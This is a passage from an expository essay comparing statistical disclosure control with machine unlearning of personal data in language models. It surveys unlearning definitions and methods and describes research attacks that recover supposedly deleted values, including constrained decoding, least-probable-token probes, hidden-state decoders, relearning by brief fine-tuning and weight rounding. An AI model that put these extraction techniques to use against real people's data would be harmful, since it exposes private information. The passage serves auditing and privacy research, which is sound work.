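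The last part is a ratio that measures how much more likely the published data are if the intruder's guess is right than they are overall. Hotz and colleagues argue that differential privacy limits only this ratio, while people should care about the product. They compare it to the risk of dying from a disease. A patient may not worry about a treatment that doubles a tiny risk, but may worry a great deal about one that adds slightly to a large risk.

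Their opponents, Jarmin and colleagues, agree in part. They accept that a tenfold rise in an attacker's confidence may be acceptable when it starts from 0.0001 and less so when it starts higher. Hotz and colleagues also cite an experiment with differentially private copies of a dataset, all made with ε = 1. Depending on where the researchers added the noise, an attacker could correctly match between 0.03% and 12% of the original records. An office that reported only ε would describe all these releases identically.

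The objection to absolute risk is that it includes what people could know without the release. In 2010, 89% of people in Montana gave their race as white alone, so anyone who knows that a person lives there can guess that person's race with 89% accuracy. Jarmin and colleagues point out that an office bound by absolute risk would have to withhold Montana's figures, although describing populations is the purpose of a census. Readers would then infer that the state was nearly uniform, and the office would have to withhold other states' figures to hide the reason. Similarly, if a neighbour already knows a man's race and marital status, his absolute risk is high before the office publishes anything, and it stays high even if the office publishes only a wildly inaccurate count of the national population.

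Jarmin and colleagues support their view by listing 13 properties that a good measure of risk should have. By their own scoring, the with-or-without comparison has nine of them and absolute risk has three at most. These scores deserve some caution, partly because most of the authors worked at the Census Bureau, which had relied on differential privacy for the 2020 census. Also, one of the properties is that general knowledge, such as the link between smoking and cancer, must not count as a breach, which anyone who prefers absolute risk already rejects. A third approach, which compares an attacker's beliefs before and after the release, has eight of the properties. It scores lower than the with-or-without comparison only because researchers know less about how its risks add up over several releases.

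That third approach matters here because the ratio in the formula above compares before with after. This matches the with-or-without comparison if the intruder already knows everybody else's record, since only the target's record is left to learn about. The two comparisons differ for the smoker outside the study, because the insurer's estimate changes a great deal after publication but none of that change comes from the smoker's record.

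Hotz, Bollinger and colleagues (2024) replied with a letter, *The key role of absolute risk in the disclosure risk assessment*, in the same journal. Jarmin and colleagues had criticised evaluations of the 2020 system by Kenny, McCartan and colleagues. In another letter, Kenny and colleagues called these criticisms unfounded. They did not dispute the theoretical properties of differential privacy, but saw the balance between privacy and accuracy as the real issue.

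*A Roadmap for Disclosure Avoidance* (2024), a US National Academies report on a household survey, finds measures of both absolute and relative risk useful. It notes that the office can control only relative risk, which is what an intruder gains beyond prior knowledge. A short National Academies brief on the same work adds that an office might allow a high relative risk where the absolute risk is low. This seems right but incomplete. An office cannot change what a neighbour already knows, but it can take that knowledge into account when deciding how much to publish.

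How much the two measures disagree depends on the value. Race in Montana is easy to guess, so the absolute risk can be 89% even when a release adds nothing about a particular resident. If the release leaves out the owner's record and there is no other source for the number, an attacker's single guess at a phone number of seven random digits is right one time in ten million. If the office includes the record and publishes with ε = 1, the guess is right at most 2.7 times in ten million, so a low with-or-without risk guarantees a low absolute risk. The guarantee weakens if the number also appears in a colleague's record, because leaving out the owner's record would then change little and an attacker might still find the number.

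## Hiding and removing in language models

A company whose language model has learned a woman's phone number from her emails has the same two options as the office with the firm's 998. It can stop the model from outputting the number, or it can replace the model with one it might have produced by training without her emails.

### What counts as removal

The usual definition of removal compares the model after unlearning with a reference model. It cannot require the two to be identical, because two training runs on the same texts give different models. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, explain that training software draws small batches of data at random, changes their order on each pass, and often runs parallel processes with uncontrolled timing.

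A toy model with one weight shows why this matters. The weight starts at 0, and each training text contains a number and moves the weight halfway towards that number. The software trains on three texts, with the numbers 10, 20 and 30, using each once in random order. The company must then delete the text with the 10.

| | Possible final weights, all equally likely |
|---|---|
| With the text | 13.75, 15, 16.25, 18.75, 20, 21.25 |
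| Without the text | 17.5, 20 |

A final weight of 20 can arise whether or not the company used the text, but the two cases differ in how often each weight occurs. *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, therefore calls unlearning exact if the models it produces have the same probability distribution as reference models (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026). In the toy example, an exact method must return 17.5 half the time and 20 the other half.

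Exact unlearning is rarely feasible for large models, so most researchers accept an approximation. One common version borrows its form from differential privacy. Let U be the model after unlearning and R a reference model, both random. Unlearning is (ε, δ)-approximate if, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R ∈ S] + δ

Pr[R ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U ∈ S] + δ

When ε and δ are both zero, this is exact unlearning. The first line limits what remains of the deleted text. Suppose one reference model in ten million would complete the woman's name with her number. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, at most about one unlearned model in 97,000 could do so. Almost all of that limit comes from δ, so a company that reported only ε would leave out the more important number.

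The second line rules out overcorrection. If 99% of reference models would invent a number when asked for hers, a method whose models all refuse to answer fails the test for any δ below 0.99.

Yoon and colleagues let researchers measure closeness on either the weights or behaviour, meaning the replies to chosen prompts under a chosen rule for picking tokens. Behaviour is easier to compare, but a system with unchanged weights would pass a behavioural test if a filter replaced every revealing reply with one that a reference model might give.

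Researchers also disagree about whether a company that trained its model with differential privacy must act on deletion requests. Bourtoule and colleagues think it must, because forgetting a text requires that it contribute nothing to the model, and differential privacy still lets it contribute a little. Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, propose a rule called deletion-as-control, under which a company may use a person's data freely until she asks for deletion. After that, its systems must not depend on her data, except through effects the data already had on other people. They prove that a company can meet an approximate version of this rule by training with differential privacy, deleting the dataset and ignoring all later requests. The two groups disagree about whether a small remaining influence is acceptable, not about the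 mathematics. A woman who objects to any use of her emails would probably side with Bourtoule and colleagues.

### Filters, prompts and decoding

Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, split a language model into three parts. The input step can rewrite the user's prompt or add to it. The network then uses its weights to give every token in the vocabulary a score. Finally, the decoding step turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. Unlearning methods differ in which part they change:

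| What changes | Methods |
|---|---|
| Input step | Added prompts |
| Weights, by further training | Refusal training, answer editing, gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation |
| Weights, by training again | Full retraining, training in separable shards |
| Decoding step | Altered decoding |
| Finished reply | Output filters |

An output filter can block the woman's phone number only if it can recognise the number. Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has probably learned from pictures of him. Similarly, a company that filters a phone number must keep the number, or something derived from it, for as long as the filter runs.

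The simplest added prompt is a hidden instruction not to discuss the woman. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning methods, describes more elaborate versions. One places examples with deliberately wrong answers before the user's question, mixed with correct examples to keep the model's other answers stable. Another stores the forget set in a searchable file. If the question matches something in the file, the software adds an instruction to keep that information confidential.

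The company can alter decoding by subtracting the scores of a second model, which it trains to memorise the forget set and little else. Suppose the original model gives the correct next digit of the phone number a score of 8 and a wrong digit a score of 5. Decoding converts scores to probabilities exponentially, so a lead of 3 makes the correct digit about 20 (e³) times as likely as the wrong one. If the second model gives these digits scores of 6 and 1, subtraction leaves 2 and 4, and the wrong digit becomes about 7 times as likely as the correct one. On other subjects, the second model scores all tokens about equally, so subtracting its scores changes little. With this method, the company responds to the woman's request by training another model on her emails.

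None of these methods changes the original weights. Hu and colleagues write the original model as (h, π, g), where h is the input step, π is the network and g is the decoding step. An added prompt replaces h with h′, and altered decoding replaces g with g′. Anyone who controls the system can restore the original h or g, and the model will answer as it did before. A filter sits after g and is just as easy to switch off. Chatbot users cannot do this, but if the company publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them gets π without any of the three protections.

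### Training the model further

In refusal training, the company replaces the answers in the forget set with phrases such as "I don't know" and trains the model on these replacements in the ordinary way. Answer editing instead uses false but plausible answers, such as a different phone number. Ren and colleagues note that false answers look more natural than refusals and help to mask the traces of unlearning. However, a false phone number may belong to somebody else, a risk that refusals do not carry.

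Both methods teach the model a new reply, whereas gradient ascent tries to reverse what the model learned. Ordinary training reduces an error called the loss, which is −log p for each token, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Gradient ascent adjusts the weights in the opposite direction to raise the loss on the forget set, and this loss can rise without limit. Lowering p from 50% to 5% raises it from 0.7 to 3.0, lowering p to 0.5% raises it to 5.3, and training can continue until the model writes nonsense on every subject. Researchers therefore usually also train on some retained texts to preserve the model's other abilities. Some also apply gradient ascent only to the sensitive tokens, such as the digits in an email signature rather than the greeting.

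Negative preference optimisation (NPO) slows the process down as it takes effect. Let r be the current probability of a passage divided by its probability under the original model. NPO minimises

(2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive number that the researcher chooses. With β = 1, the pressure to make the passage less likely is 2r/(1 + r) times the pressure under gradient ascent. At the start r is 1, and the two are equal. Once the passage is a hundred times less likely than it was, the pressure from NPO has fallen to about 2% of the pressure from gradient ascent, so the model is less likely to collapse.

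Ren and colleagues classify methods by intention and count gradient ascent and NPO as attempts at removal, while Yoon and colleagues classify them by what they guarantee and count both as suppression. The second classification seems more useful to an auditor, partly because Ren and colleagues themselves doubt that the intention succeeds and know of no theory that guarantees it. The formula only makes the model perform badly when the deleted material appears in the prompt, which is different from producing the model that would have existed without that material. Reversing the direction of training does not retrace its path either, because it starts from the finished model, which all the later texts have also shaped.

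Ren and colleagues also report that the unlearned model often failed to answer an ordinary question when it was placed next to a question about deleted data. The model apparently still detected the deleted material and treated it as a signal to answer badly. A reference model could not do this, because it would have nothing to detect. Attempts to recover deleted values from such unlearned models have often succeeded.

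Some of these methods do not change the original weights. To save computing power, developers often freeze those weights and train a small add-on, a technique called LoRA. Ren and colleagues point out that such a model cannot have erased anything, whatever formula the developer used. As long as the add-on is a separate file, removing it restores the original model.

### Training the model again

Retraining from scratch without the woman's emails is exact unlearning, because it produces a reference model by definition. But the company has to discard all its earlier training, and *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) calls even partial retraining prohibitively expensive for models with billions of weights.

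Bourtoule and colleagues devised an exact method that takes less computation than full retraining, called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. The company divides its training data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers by vote. If someone asks the company to delete a text, it retrains only the model whose shard contained that text. An office could update a table in much the same way, by recomputing only the affected region's total.

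Slicing saves more time. The software divides each shard into slices, adds them to training one at a time, and saves a copy of the weights before adding each one. If the deleted text was in the 30th of 50 slices, training can restart from the copy saved before that slice.

With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled eight deletion requests on a dataset of purchases 4.63 times as fast as retraining from scratch, and lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it handled 39 requests only 1.36 times as fast as retraining. It also lost 19.45 points of accuracy there, because each model was trained on too little data to learn the harder task. Starting from models already trained on other data reduced the loss to about 2 points.

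These models sorted things into categories. To use SISA for a chatbot, a company would have to train and run many language models, each on only a fraction of the large amount of text a language model needs. The company would also have to choose SISA before training, because Bogen and colleagues note that nobody can convert an existing model, such as Meta's Llama 3 405B, afterwards.

### How far the comparison with tables goes

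The methods for language models correspond fairly closely to what a statistical office can do with a table:

| Published table | Language model |
|---|---|
| Blank cell | Refusal |
| Figure altered by noise | False answer |
| Totals that include the hidden record | Weights that the deleted text helped to shape |
| Table recomputed without the record | Reference model |
| Two tables that differ by one record | The model before and after unlearning |

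The third row matters most for an audit. A refusal does not show that the company took the woman's emails out of the weights, just as a blank cell does not show that the office took the firm out of the total. In an example from Yoon and colleagues, a company trains its model on worked solutions to mathematics problems that it had no permission to use, and later has to make the model unlearn them. The model can refuse to answer every one of those problems and still be better at mathematics because it trained on the solutions.

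The last row has a precedent in *Learn What You Want to Unlearn*, a 2024 paper that likens comparing a model before and after unlearning to comparing the answers to two database queries.

The rest of the comparison is an argument that combines work from two fields. Bogen and colleagues, Ren and colleagues, and Yoon and colleagues all separate removal from suppression, but none of them takes the distinction from disclosure control. Secure centres that let researchers analyse confidential data have begun to treat trained models as outputs that need checking. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) found that the centres' rules typically covered tables and graphs, and that most models are too complex to check by hand. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) presents software that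 runs various attacks on a model before the centre releases it.

Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026), in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, come closer to a common test. They compare a release made with a person's records to one made without them, as draft guidelines of the European Data Protection Board do, and apply this comparison to statistics and trained models. Cohen and colleagues cover both with a single definition of deletion. In one of their examples, a company runs a public phone directory and publishes weekly counts of its users. When a user asks for deletion, the company removes her listing but leaves the counts unchanged, because differential privacy already limits her effect on them.

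The two fields' terms do not match exactly. Bogen and colleagues use "suppression" to mean hiding something, as in "cell suppression". But *The Adverse Effects of Omitting Records in Differential Privacy*, by Miranda-Pascual, Parra-Arnau and Strufe, uses the word for a disclosure-control method that deletes whole records.

Tables and models also differ. A blank cell is blank for every reader, but whether a model refuses depends on how the user asks. The office can also compute a feasibility interval for the blank figure. An auditor can try to extract a phone number from a model but cannot calculate an interval for it, because no similar equations connect the number to the model's weights.

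Another difference is that the weights of a language model are not sums. Simple models can come close to a table, and Brännvall and colleagues point out that the few coefficients of a linear regression come from summary statistics of the data. But Cao and Yang's subtraction method already fails in the toy model with one weight, because the effect of removing a text depends on the order in which the software used the texts. Removing the text 10 changes the final weight from 21.25 to 20 if the order was 10, 20, 30, but from 15 to 20 if the order was 20, 30, 10.

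Researchers have tried subtraction on language models anyway, using a method called task arithmetic that Ren and colleagues describe. They train a copy of the model further on the forget set, calculate how much each weight changed, and subtract a multiple of that change from the original weight. But the change reflects how the texts affect a finished model that has probably already seen them, which may be quite different from how they affected the model during its original training.

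Retraining also involves randomness. The office gets 55,602 every time it recomputes its total without the firm, but a company that retrains gets one of many possible models. The influence of a text is therefore a difference between two distributions, and comparing one model with one reference model can mislead, as the final weight of 20 in the toy example shows.

Finally, a firm usually sends a survey one return, but a person may appear in hundreds of training texts. This undermines SISA in particular. If a company assigns texts to M shards at random, k texts will on average fall into

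M · (1 − (1 − 1/M)^k)

of them. With 10 shards, 20 texts reach 8.8 on average. A few hundred emails would almost certainly reach all 10, and the company would have to retrain every model. *IDSISA* (2026) reports that a typical request affected 8 or 9 of 10 shards under random assignment, and reduces this to 4 or 5 by taking the influence of the data into account when dividing it. Its experiments used small networks. A company could put all of one person's texts into the same shard if it knew which texts were hers, but web pages rarely come with that information.

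It is also unclear which texts count as hers, a question that does not arise for an office with one return per firm. Her signature may be quoted in a reply from a colleague who has not asked for any removal. Cohen and colleagues discuss a user who copies another person's posts on a public bulletin board. Under their definition, the copies can stay after the original author deletes the posts.

### Whether to call it all unlearning

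Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for methods that aim to match a reference model. They would name other methods for what they do, such as suppression, editing or refusal. Their first reason is that the goals differ in kind. A forget set is a definite list of texts, and the standard of success follows from it. A request to "forget Stephen King" might cover his biography, his novels, quotations from them or the films based on them, and somebody has to decide which.

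Their second reason is that the shared name encourages the wrong measurements. Many papers describe their goal as deleting data but score a method by how little the model's answers overlap with the correct ones. A model that refuses every question gets a perfect score. A reference model may score worse, because it can guess part of an answer or have learned it from text that stayed in the training data.

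Others see less need for a strict term. Ren and colleagues use "unlearning" for both removal and suppression, and think that suppression will often be enough in commercial products and can take priority over removal. Bogen and colleagues also use it for both, though they say suppression arguably has nothing to do with unlearning. They avoid the term "exact unlearning" because readers may think it means the model has perfectly forgotten something, when it only means that the company trained the model without certain texts.

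One compromise is to keep the broad word "unlearning" and qualify it, as in "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning". Yoon and colleagues find this reasonable, provided that each qualifier comes with a stated guarantee and a baseline. That condition matters more than the choice of word, because without it a company could claim to have completed "data unlearning" with only a count of refusals as evidence, and an auditor would not know which reference model to compare the company's model with.

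## Tests that try to get the value back

Most benchmarks for deleting personal data rely on an output test, in which researchers ask the unlearned model for a value and count how often the reply contains it.

### Counting the leaks

Parii, van Osch and Sun (2025) present the UnlearnPII benchmark in *Machine Unlearning of Personally Identifiable Information in Large Language Models*. They invented 225 people and wrote ten questions and answers about each, covering phone numbers, bank accounts, diseases and other personal details. They trained models to memorise the answers, applied unlearning methods to a tenth of the answers, and measured the extraction success rate, which is the share of prompts that draw out the right person's value.

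How often a model reveals the value depends heavily on how the researchers word the question. They trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model, to prefer "I don't know" to the true answer. It still gave the value for 25% of the original questions and 75.5% of the reworded ones. Another method, PERMU, trains the model to answer roughly as it would if the person's name were garbled. That model leaked 0.22% of values when asked the original questions, but 12.3% when the questions reversed the relationship between two details. A reference model leaked 1.5% on the reversed questions.

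One of Parii and colleagues' models replied "I don't know" to everything, so its extraction success rate was zero by definition. The reference model's rate was 0.5% on the original questions, because it can guess some usernames from people's names. The team left the refusing model out of their main results because it had become useless, but it would have ranked first on extraction rate alone.

*UnPII* (Jeon, Kwon and Koo, 2026) combines three scores. The first counts a reply as a success if it lacks the correct value, and the second measures whether the model still handles other subjects. The third rewards the model for also forgetting people outside the forget set. A model that refuses every personal question and otherwise works normally would do well on all three. A reference model would fail the third, because it trained on those other people's data and would still state it. The overall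 score is a harmonic mean, so one low score reduces it sharply. A reference model with 100%, 100% and 5% would get about 14%. This scoring may suit a company that wants no personal data in its model, but not one that has to delete a single person's record. Jeon and colleagues warn that the combined score gives no worst-case guarantee.

*RWKU* (2024) has 13,131 prompts about 200 real celebrities, and some of the prompts are designed to trick the model into answering. According to *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), researchers score each reply by how much its wording overlaps with the correct answer, so a refusal again looks like perfect forgetting. The benchmark also includes questions about related people whose information the model should retain. These questions can detect a model that refuses everything, but not one that refuses only questions about the target.

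Asking each question only once can also miss much of what a model retains. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) used negative preference optimisation (NPO) to make a model unlearn facts about invented authors. The model scored 18.6 for correct answers when it answered each question once and 75.9 when they drew 64 random answers. The original model scored 26.7 and 84.3, so the unlearning did little to stop a user who asks repeatedly.

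### Four hundred invented people

Hu and colleagues wanted to know whether a model that no longer outputs a value still stores it. Privacy law makes it hard to publish a test set of real private data, so they invented 400 people by pairing each of 20 first names with 20 surnames. Each person got a birth year, a blood type, a Canadian postcode and a nine-digit social insurance number. They worded the question about each detail in four ways, which produced 6,400 question-answer pairs. They then trained two openly available models, DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B, to memorise the pairs.

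They then deleted one kind of detail at a time, for 20 people when it was a birth year or blood type and for five when it was a postcode or insurance number. They compared five methods: refusal training, NPO, gradient ascent alone, and two variants of gradient ascent that also train on data about retained people to limit the damage.

Their forget quality score is the average error of the model's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The error for a postcode is the share of its six characters that are wrong. The error for a birth year is the difference in years divided by 20, capped at 1. A reply without digits is treated as the year 0, so it scores 1, whereas a random guess between 1975 and 2005 would score about 0.49 on average. Here too, a refusal gets a higher score than a guess from a model that was never trained on the person's data.

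Refusal training was easy to undo. The researchers gave the model the question together with the start of the answer, such as "Emma Harris's year of birth is", and allowed it to continue only with characters that could form a valid value. Since it could not write "I don't know", it wrote the most probable digits instead, and these were usually right:

| Forget quality after refusal training | DeepSeek-7B, ordinary question | DeepSeek-7B, valid characters only | Qwen3-8B, ordinary question | Qwen3-8B, valid characters only |
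|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| Blood type | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Postcode | 0.47 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Insurance number | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.27 |

A score of 0.03 for birth years means that the answers were off by an average of 0.6 years.

After gradient ascent, a test should look for the least likely value instead of the most likely, because the method keeps lowering the true value's probability even after the model has stopped stating it. Suppose the next digit of a postcode is 5. A reference model with no information about it might give each of the ten digits a probability of around 10%. After gradient ascent, the model might give nearly all its probability to nonsense, one in ten thousand to each of the nine wrong digits, and one in a billion to the 5. The 5 will practically never appear in a reply, but anyone who ranks the ten digits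 by probability will find it at the bottom.

Hu and colleagues therefore picked the *least* probable valid character at each step. One of their invented people, Taylor Zimmerman, has the postcode N5J2E7. After unlearning with one of the two gradient ascent variants, the model answered the ordinary question with a string of sevens, sixes and eights. Choosing the most probable valid characters gave J7B1B1, and choosing the least probable gave N5J2E7. This format allows 26³ × 10³ (about 17.6 million) strings, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

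This variant had scored 100% on postcodes under the ordinary questions, and the probe recovered about 97% of the postcode characters, getting roughly four of 120 wrong. That figure comes from only five people and 20 questions. The researchers also tracked both scores for the other variant during unlearning. The longer they trained it, the better it did on the ordinary questions and the more the probe recovered.

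NPO resisted recovery better, probably because it lowers the value's probability less strongly as the value becomes less likely, so the value does not end up at the bottom of the ranking. Picking the most or least probable characters recovered little. The researchers then had the model list its N most probable postcodes and compared the one closest to the true postcode with the closest of N random postcodes. For lists of ten or more, the model's closest postcode was always nearer, so some trace of the postcodes seems to remain. This is much weaker than recovering a postcode, and the comparison used random strings rather than a reference model's list.

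They also report that NPO scored only 0.55 on birth years and take this as a sign of incomplete forgetting. But a model not trained on data about these people should score about the same as a random guess, which is 0.49. NPO is closer to that than the methods that scored above 0.8.

The strongest evidence comes from a reference model, which Hu and colleagues trained in the same way but without the forget set. The lowest-probability probe left this model's scores for postcodes and insurance numbers unchanged and moved the other two slightly, in opposite directions. This control matters because the prompt contains the name, the opening of the answer and the exact format, and for birth years even the possible first digits, which might be enough help for any model to produce plausible values. With the same help, the reference model did no better than guessing, so the postcodes that the unlearned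 models produced must have come from the deleted records.

The experiment still favours the auditor in two ways. The models were trained on the invented data 30 times, which is probably more exposure than most people's phone numbers get. The auditor also knows which method the developer used, and therefore whether to look at the top or the bottom of the ranking. Someone who did not know could try both, but would have two candidates for each value.

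A developer can defeat the probe by unlearning more aggressively, but the model then also loses information it should keep. In one setting where the probe recovered nothing, the model could hardly answer questions about the people whose data it was meant to retain.

### Reading the internal signals

Hu and colleagues looked only at the probabilities a model gives to each token. An auditor with full access can also examine the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next as the model processes text. The model turns only the last hidden state into token scores.

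Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that a value can remain in a hidden state without affecting any reply. For example, suppose the last hidden state consists of two numbers, a and b, and the scores of three tokens are a + b, 2a + b and b. Adding 5 to b raises all three scores by 5, but the probabilities stay the same because they depend only on the differences between scores. So b could encode someone's postcode, which users couldn't detect from the replies but anyone who reads the hidden state could see.

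In the general version, ε measures how unevenly a change in one direction of the hidden state shifts the token scores. In the example, ε is 0 for changes in b. Under the theorem's assumptions about random variation in the hidden state, the information that the next token reveals about the secret is at most

ε² · Var(μ)

where μ is the average strength of the secret's signal in that direction. The theorem also gives a minimum for the information in the hidden state, and that minimum does not depend on ε. Training can therefore bring ε to 0 and stop every leak in the output while all the information stays inside. The theorem shows only that this can happen, not that any particular method does it.

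To see whether this happens, they attached a small decoder to each layer of several unlearned models. They trained the decoders on 80% of the deleted questions and answers and tested them on the other 20%. One deleted news story gave 2005 as the year of Elton John's stag party. A model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but the decoder on an earlier layer answered 2005. On most tests, the decoders produced more of the deleted material than the models' own replies did. However, they compared these results with the original model rather than a reference model, so some of the correct answers may be guesses.

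Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, included a reference model. They trained one simple classifier on the hidden states of the original model and another on those of the unlearned model. Each classifier predicted whether a text belonged to the forget set, and training pushed the two to agree. Information about the forget set that both classifiers can extract has survived unlearning. Goel and colleagues call this residual knowledge and measure it in bits.

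For an 8-billion-weight Llama model and questions about invented authors, they found 0.002 bits in the reference model, 0.41 after gradient ascent, 0.26 after NPO and 0.08 after representation misdirection (RMU), a method that pushes the hidden states for deleted material in a random direction. If half the tested texts came from the forget set, 0.41 bits corresponds to a classifier that is right about 86% of the time, 0.08 bits to one that is right about 66% of the time, and 0.002 bits to one that does little better than chance.

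These figures measure whether the network still processes the deleted texts differently, not whether anyone can extract a phone number from it. But models with more residual knowledge were also easier to attack by further training, with correlations between 0.60 and 0.71 in three families of models. The correlations were only 0.39 to 0.51 for a standard membership inference score, which estimates from a model's probabilities whether a text was in its training data.

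### Training the value back

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrivUn*, tried relearning on 19 unlearning methods, using names and contact details from the Enron emails and a 3-billion-weight Llama model. They first asked for each detail directly. They then asked again with a few worked examples in the prompt, and finally after training the model on 50 examples. The table gives the share of deleted details that came back for four of the methods. "Preference for refusals" means training the model to prefer "I don't know" to the true answer:

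| | Direct question | Examples in the prompt | After brief training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14.5% | 29.9% | 60.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5% | 0.5% | 54.3% |
| NPO | 0.5% | 0.2% | 56.8% |
| Preference for refusals | 0.0% | 30.6% | 66.0% |
| RMU | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.3% |
| Reference model | 0.02% | 5.0% | 13.1% |

All four methods would have passed an output test. A few examples in the prompt undid the preference for refusals, and brief training brought back more than half of the details after gradient ascent and NPO.

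The 13.1% in the last row is the baseline for the other rows. In this experiment, the reference model was not trained on the emails, but many work addresses follow a pattern that a model can learn from 50 examples. The underlying Llama model may also have been trained on the Enron emails before the experiment, since they have been public for years, but neither explanation accounts for the 56.8%.

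The comparison is uneven because the original model, the reference model and the NPO model went through the 50 examples three times, while the other three models went through them ten times. RMU's 18.3% might therefore be no worse than what a reference model would give after ten passes. But RMU damaged the model badly, cutting its score on ordinary questions from 27.4 to 8.4.

Chen and colleagues repeated the test with the birth dates and birthplaces of invented authors, which no model could have learned beforehand. Brief training brought back 26.2% of the deleted details after gradient ascent and 38.1% after NPO, compared with 2.1% for the reference model.

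They call this pattern shallow forgetting and looked for its cause in the model's layers. After NPO, the hidden states' similarity to the original model's stayed above 0.98 (1 means identical) until layer 24 of 28, then fell sharply. A little training can apparently reconnect the last few layers to what the earlier ones still contain.

They also found that unlearning spreads to people whose data nobody asked to delete. In one experiment, they applied gradient ascent to 20% of the contact details while training on retained news articles. The other 80% nearly stopped leaking as well, and brief further training brought back 53.1% of the first group and 53.3% of the second. The spread depended on how similarly two records would change the weights in training, with a correlation of 0.73 for plain gradient ascent, rather than on who had emailed whom.

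Chen and colleagues see this ripple effect as a possible advantage for companies that cannot find all the private data in their training texts. For an individual request, it is a warning sign, because a model trained without one woman's emails would still give out her colleagues' numbers about as often as before. If the model stops giving out those numbers too, the method has probably taught it to withhold contact details in general, and a little more training can reverse that for everyone.

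Relearning can also mislead in the other direction, by teaching the model something new. Reisizadeh and colleagues measured how closely models' continuations of deleted news articles matched the originals. The original model scored 56.3. Unlearning by gradient ascent combined with training on retained text lowered the score to 22.5, and 75 steps of training on a small part of the deleted material then raised it to 73.2. Because this is higher than the original model's score, the attack cannot simply have restored a memory. In *RepSelect* (2026), the attacker trains on 400 of the 801 deleted passages about ten famous people, and these probably share many facts with the other 401. A relearning result is therefore hard to interpret unless the auditor gives a reference model the same training.

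*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), which covered six methods and two models, reports cases where further training did not restore what the model had lost. In those cases, unlearning had damaged the hidden states more deeply.

### Rounding the weights

The easiest recovery attack is quantisation, which needs no training or clever prompts. It stores each weight with fewer digits, and companies often do this to save memory. With 4 bits per weight, only 16 values are available.

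*QUAIL* (2026) explains why rounding a model's weights can undo unlearning. Suppose the weights lie between −1 and 1, so the 16 values they can round to are 0.125 apart. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.51 to 0.53, both numbers round to 0.5, and the change disappears. When this happens to enough weights, the rounded unlearned model is almost the same as the rounded original.

Deleted knowledge can return when a model's weights are rounded to 4 bits, and the amount varies. In *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026), it returned with every gradient-based method tested, but the recovery scores rose by only 0.06 to 0.07. Researchers have since designed methods to survive rounding. The method in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) changes only about 0.1% of the weights. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports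 mixed results for another method. With 4-bit weights, the model's score on questions about deleted books fell by 5.4 points, but its score on deleted news rose by 9.4 points to 28.8.

For the invented people, rounding alone recovered very little. After gradient ascent, the forget quality was 1.00 for birth years and 0.87 for insurance numbers, and 4-bit rounding changed neither. One likely reason is that Hu and colleagues had trained extensively to remove these details, in some cases with more than 100 passes over the forget set, which moved many weights too far for rounding to undo the change.

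Rounding could even protect the values. With the variant of gradient ascent that had scored 100% on postcodes, the lowest-probability probe reduced the forget quality of insurance numbers to 0.11 at full precision, but only to 0.80 with 4-bit weights. The rounding presumably scrambled the order at the bottom of the ranking. An auditor who tests only the compressed model that customers use could miss a value that is easy to read from the full-precision copy on the company's servers.

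### What a failed attempt proves

If an auditor recovers a phone number from an unlearned model and cannot get it from a reference model in the same way, the unlearned model still contains the number. If the auditor fails to recover it, the number may still be there, because another attempt might succeed.

Test results for RMU depend heavily on the probe. The method's developers attached simple classifiers to each layer and used them to answer multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. The classifiers did badly, which suggested that the knowledge was gone. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead used decoders that could write out full answers, and recovered a substantial amount of the knowledge from the layers of an RMU model. They point out that a model can fail every multiple-choice question and still hold the answers, because changing the ranking of a few tokens is enough to make it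 fail.

Hu and colleagues build this asymmetry into their definitions. They call an unlearned model α-effective if its forget quality is at least α under ordinary questions, and β-robust if some audit can bring that quality down to β or below. For the postcodes that scored 100%, α is 1 and β is about 0.03. A better audit can lower β but never raise it, so any published β is an upper bound on the model's robustness. The researchers describe their own probes as simple and far from optimal.

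The same applies to residual knowledge, because the method of Goel and colleagues estimates a minimum. They argue that this suits an audit, since a high score is enough to fail a model. A score near zero does not certify unlearning, though they suggest it might, because any amount of information could remain above that minimum.

When a statistical office blanks a cell in a table, it can calculate the cell's feasibility interval, the range of values consistent with the rest of the table. No analysis of the table alone can rule out either end of that range. An auditor cannot calculate such a range for a phone number in a language model. If every attempt to recover the number fails, the auditor can report what they tried, with what access and how much computing power, but not how close the next attempt might come.

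## Tests that compare the model with one trained without the record

An influence test compares the unlearned model with a definite target, a model trained without the forget set. Trying to recover a phone number has no such fixed target, because the auditor can always try another attack. For an influence test, the auditor trains one or more reference models without the forget set, chooses a statistic, such as the loss on the deleted texts, and computes it for every model. If the unlearned model's value lies outside the reference models' range, the company does not have the model it would have had without the data.

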